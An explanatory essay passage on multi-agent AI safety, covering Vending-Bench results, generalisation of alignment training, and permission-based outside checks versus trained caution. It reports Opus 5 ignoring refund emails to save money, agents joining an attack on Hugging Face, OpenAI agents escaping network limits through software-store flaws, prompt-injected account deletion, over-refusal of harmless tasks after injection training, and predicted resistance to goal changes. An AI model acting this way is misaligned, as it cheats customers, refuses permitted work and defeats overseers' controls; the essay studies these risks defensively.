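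TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and had no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won. If Anthropic also left the component out of Fable 5 and Opus 5, something else in their training must be able to produce the same behaviour. If it put the component back, their results would support the original explanation.

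Vending-Bench's instructions are to do whatever it takes to make money, so its results show how models behave when ruthlessness is encouraged. They might behave less ruthlessly under ordinary business instructions. Good conduct in the benchmark also doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol paid its customers' refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, but dozens of agents running on the same model seem to have joined the attack on Hugging Face.

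Anderson expects more side effects as developers try other kinds of multi-agent training. Rewarding agents for their individual share of a team's work could encourage them to claim credit for what others did or to hide their own work to prevent copying. Competitive training could teach them to exploit others, and training them to resist outside influence could make them keep their current goal when a person tries to change it. Apart from the Vending-Bench results, these are mostly predictions, but they follow from what each kind of training would reward.

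### Getting good behaviour to carry over

If narrow training can spread bad habits, it might also spread good ones. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but made no difference in separate audits.

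This is some of the best evidence that caution can carry over to situations unlike those in training, and it fits Askell and Carlsmith's view that a model generalises better when it understands the reasons for a rule. It also suggests that a developer could waste effort on multi-agent safety by training a model on hundreds of transcripts of pushy peers and testing it on more of the same. The model could get an excellent score, but that would be weak evidence of how it behaves in other situations.

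Jack Lindsey, writing about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, was less optimistic. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right, since Kutasov and colleagues show that well-chosen training can carry over, while Lindsey describes what often happens in practice. The dilemmas a person puts to a model are also quite different from the orders an orchestrator sends, so training that carries over to the dilemmas may not carry over to the orders.

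Training several models together for safety would raise the same problem with partners instead of situations. Models that practise only with each other may pick up habits that depend on those particular partners. For instance, a model might learn to trust any teammate that reports its work in a certain style, because every honest partner in training wrote that way, and a hostile agent could copy the style. Researchers could check for this by leaving some models out of training, preferably ones from other developers, and using them only in the final test. If the trained model refuses 99% of harmful requests from familiar partners but 80% from new ones, some of its apparent safety depends on the partners it trained with.

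The test should also include honest newcomers, because a model could look safe with strangers by refusing to work with any of them. In Peigné and colleagues' laboratory, general warnings similarly made GPT-4o turn down harmless requests.

### The case for limits outside the model

Li and Zhao think that most of this effort is aimed at the wrong place. They argue that safe action "cannot be installed in weights", the numbers in a model that training adjusts. If A is the authority a user has granted and auth(a) is the authority that an action a uses, the action stays within bounds when

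auth(a) ⊆ A

Under one proposal, an action may use only what the user has granted. Its proponents argue that because a model doesn't read the user's grant, training can only teach it to react to surface features that happen to go with dangerous requests. They want an outside check that would compare each action with a record of the grant, then allow the action, narrow it or ask a person.

Li and Zhao also argue that the usual tests overlook agents' use of unnecessary authority. Suppose two agents complete the same honest task, one with access to a single folder and the other with access to the whole account. A test that records only whether a model refused will score them equally, although the second used far more authority than it needed. Li and Zhao propose scoring three things separately: whether the agent did the task, whether it stayed within its authority, and whether it resisted instructions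 from outsiders.

In one study, models trained to reject prompt injections failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the model without that training. The trained models also missed attacks that lacked the usual warning signs. When retrieved text asked for the deletion of a user's account as a "QA" demonstration, the original model refused, while a trained one complied in 78% of such attacks. Another study found that even leading models without this training kept to the least authority they needed in under 15% of requests. Broad tools were easier to choose because they tended to require fewer details than narrow ones.

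These results are a strong warning against narrow training on attack examples, and they fit what Kutasov and colleagues found about training on cases close to the test. But they don't rule out storing caution about actions in a model's weights, and the account-deletion example suggests this is possible. The original model refused to delete the account, so its earlier training had already given it some useful judgement. Li and Zhao write that the defence took away judgement the model already had.

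A developer who has a record of A for the checking program can supply the missing information by showing the model the same record. The case for the outside check then rests on reliability. That is still a good reason to have one, because persuasion can lead a model to break a rule it has read but doesn't affect a program that compares an action with a list of permissions.

Permissions also don't prevent an agent from doing harm within its authority. A vending-machine agent needs permission to write to suppliers, and it can use that permission to report a genuine quote or invent one. Li and Zhao accept that training can address harmful text, and they could answer that a lie is harmful text. But a monitor can't determine from the words "another distributor offered less" whether the claim is true. The agent has access to the quotes it received, so its own honesty is the simplest protection.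 The refund emails that Opus 5 ignored are an even harder case, because there was no action to block.

The July incident supports both sides. OpenAI's agents got past its network limits by exploiting previously unknown flaws in their shared software store, and found another way out after OpenAI repaired the store. But OpenAI had given many agents the same login for the store, the sort of loose permission that Li and Zhao object to. OpenAI concluded that no single control should count as fully robust, and is adding several independent ones.

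Limits and training can also make each other more effective. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 gets through a sandbox, attempts are independent, and 1,200 agents make 1,000 attempts each. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,200,000 ≈ 99.999%

If better training or instructions cut the number of attempts a hundredfold, the chance of an escape falls to about 11%. Making the sandbox a hundred times harder to escape has the same effect, and doing both lowers the chance to about 0.1%. This is a reason to keep defences in the model even when there is outside enforcement, contrary to what Li and Zhao suggest, although it may well be right to remove the particular defences that backfire.

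Delegation is where outside limits could help most, because a subagent usually can't see what the user originally asked for. OpenAI's Model Spec recommends recording the agreed scope in a structured form, with fields for permitted tools, maximum cost and a time limit, so that the platform can enforce it. The software could pass this record down the chain and check every subagent's actions against it:

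A(subagent) ⊆ A(orchestrator) ⊆ A(user's grant)

In Lupinacci and colleagues' peer attack, the user had only asked a question. Checking actions against the permissions implied by that question could have blocked the malware, regardless of how the second agent judged the order or how many agents had passed it along. Those permissions have to come from the user's request, not from the tools of the agent that sends the order, since an orchestrator often delegates a job because it lacks the tools to do it.

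The grant is easy to write for a question about a document, but much harder for a request like "get the website working again", which might require deleting files, changing passwords or restarting a server. With a narrow grant, the agent would have to stop every few minutes to ask for approval, and OpenAI warns that people who get too many such requests start approving them automatically. A broad grant would leave most decisions to the model's own caution.
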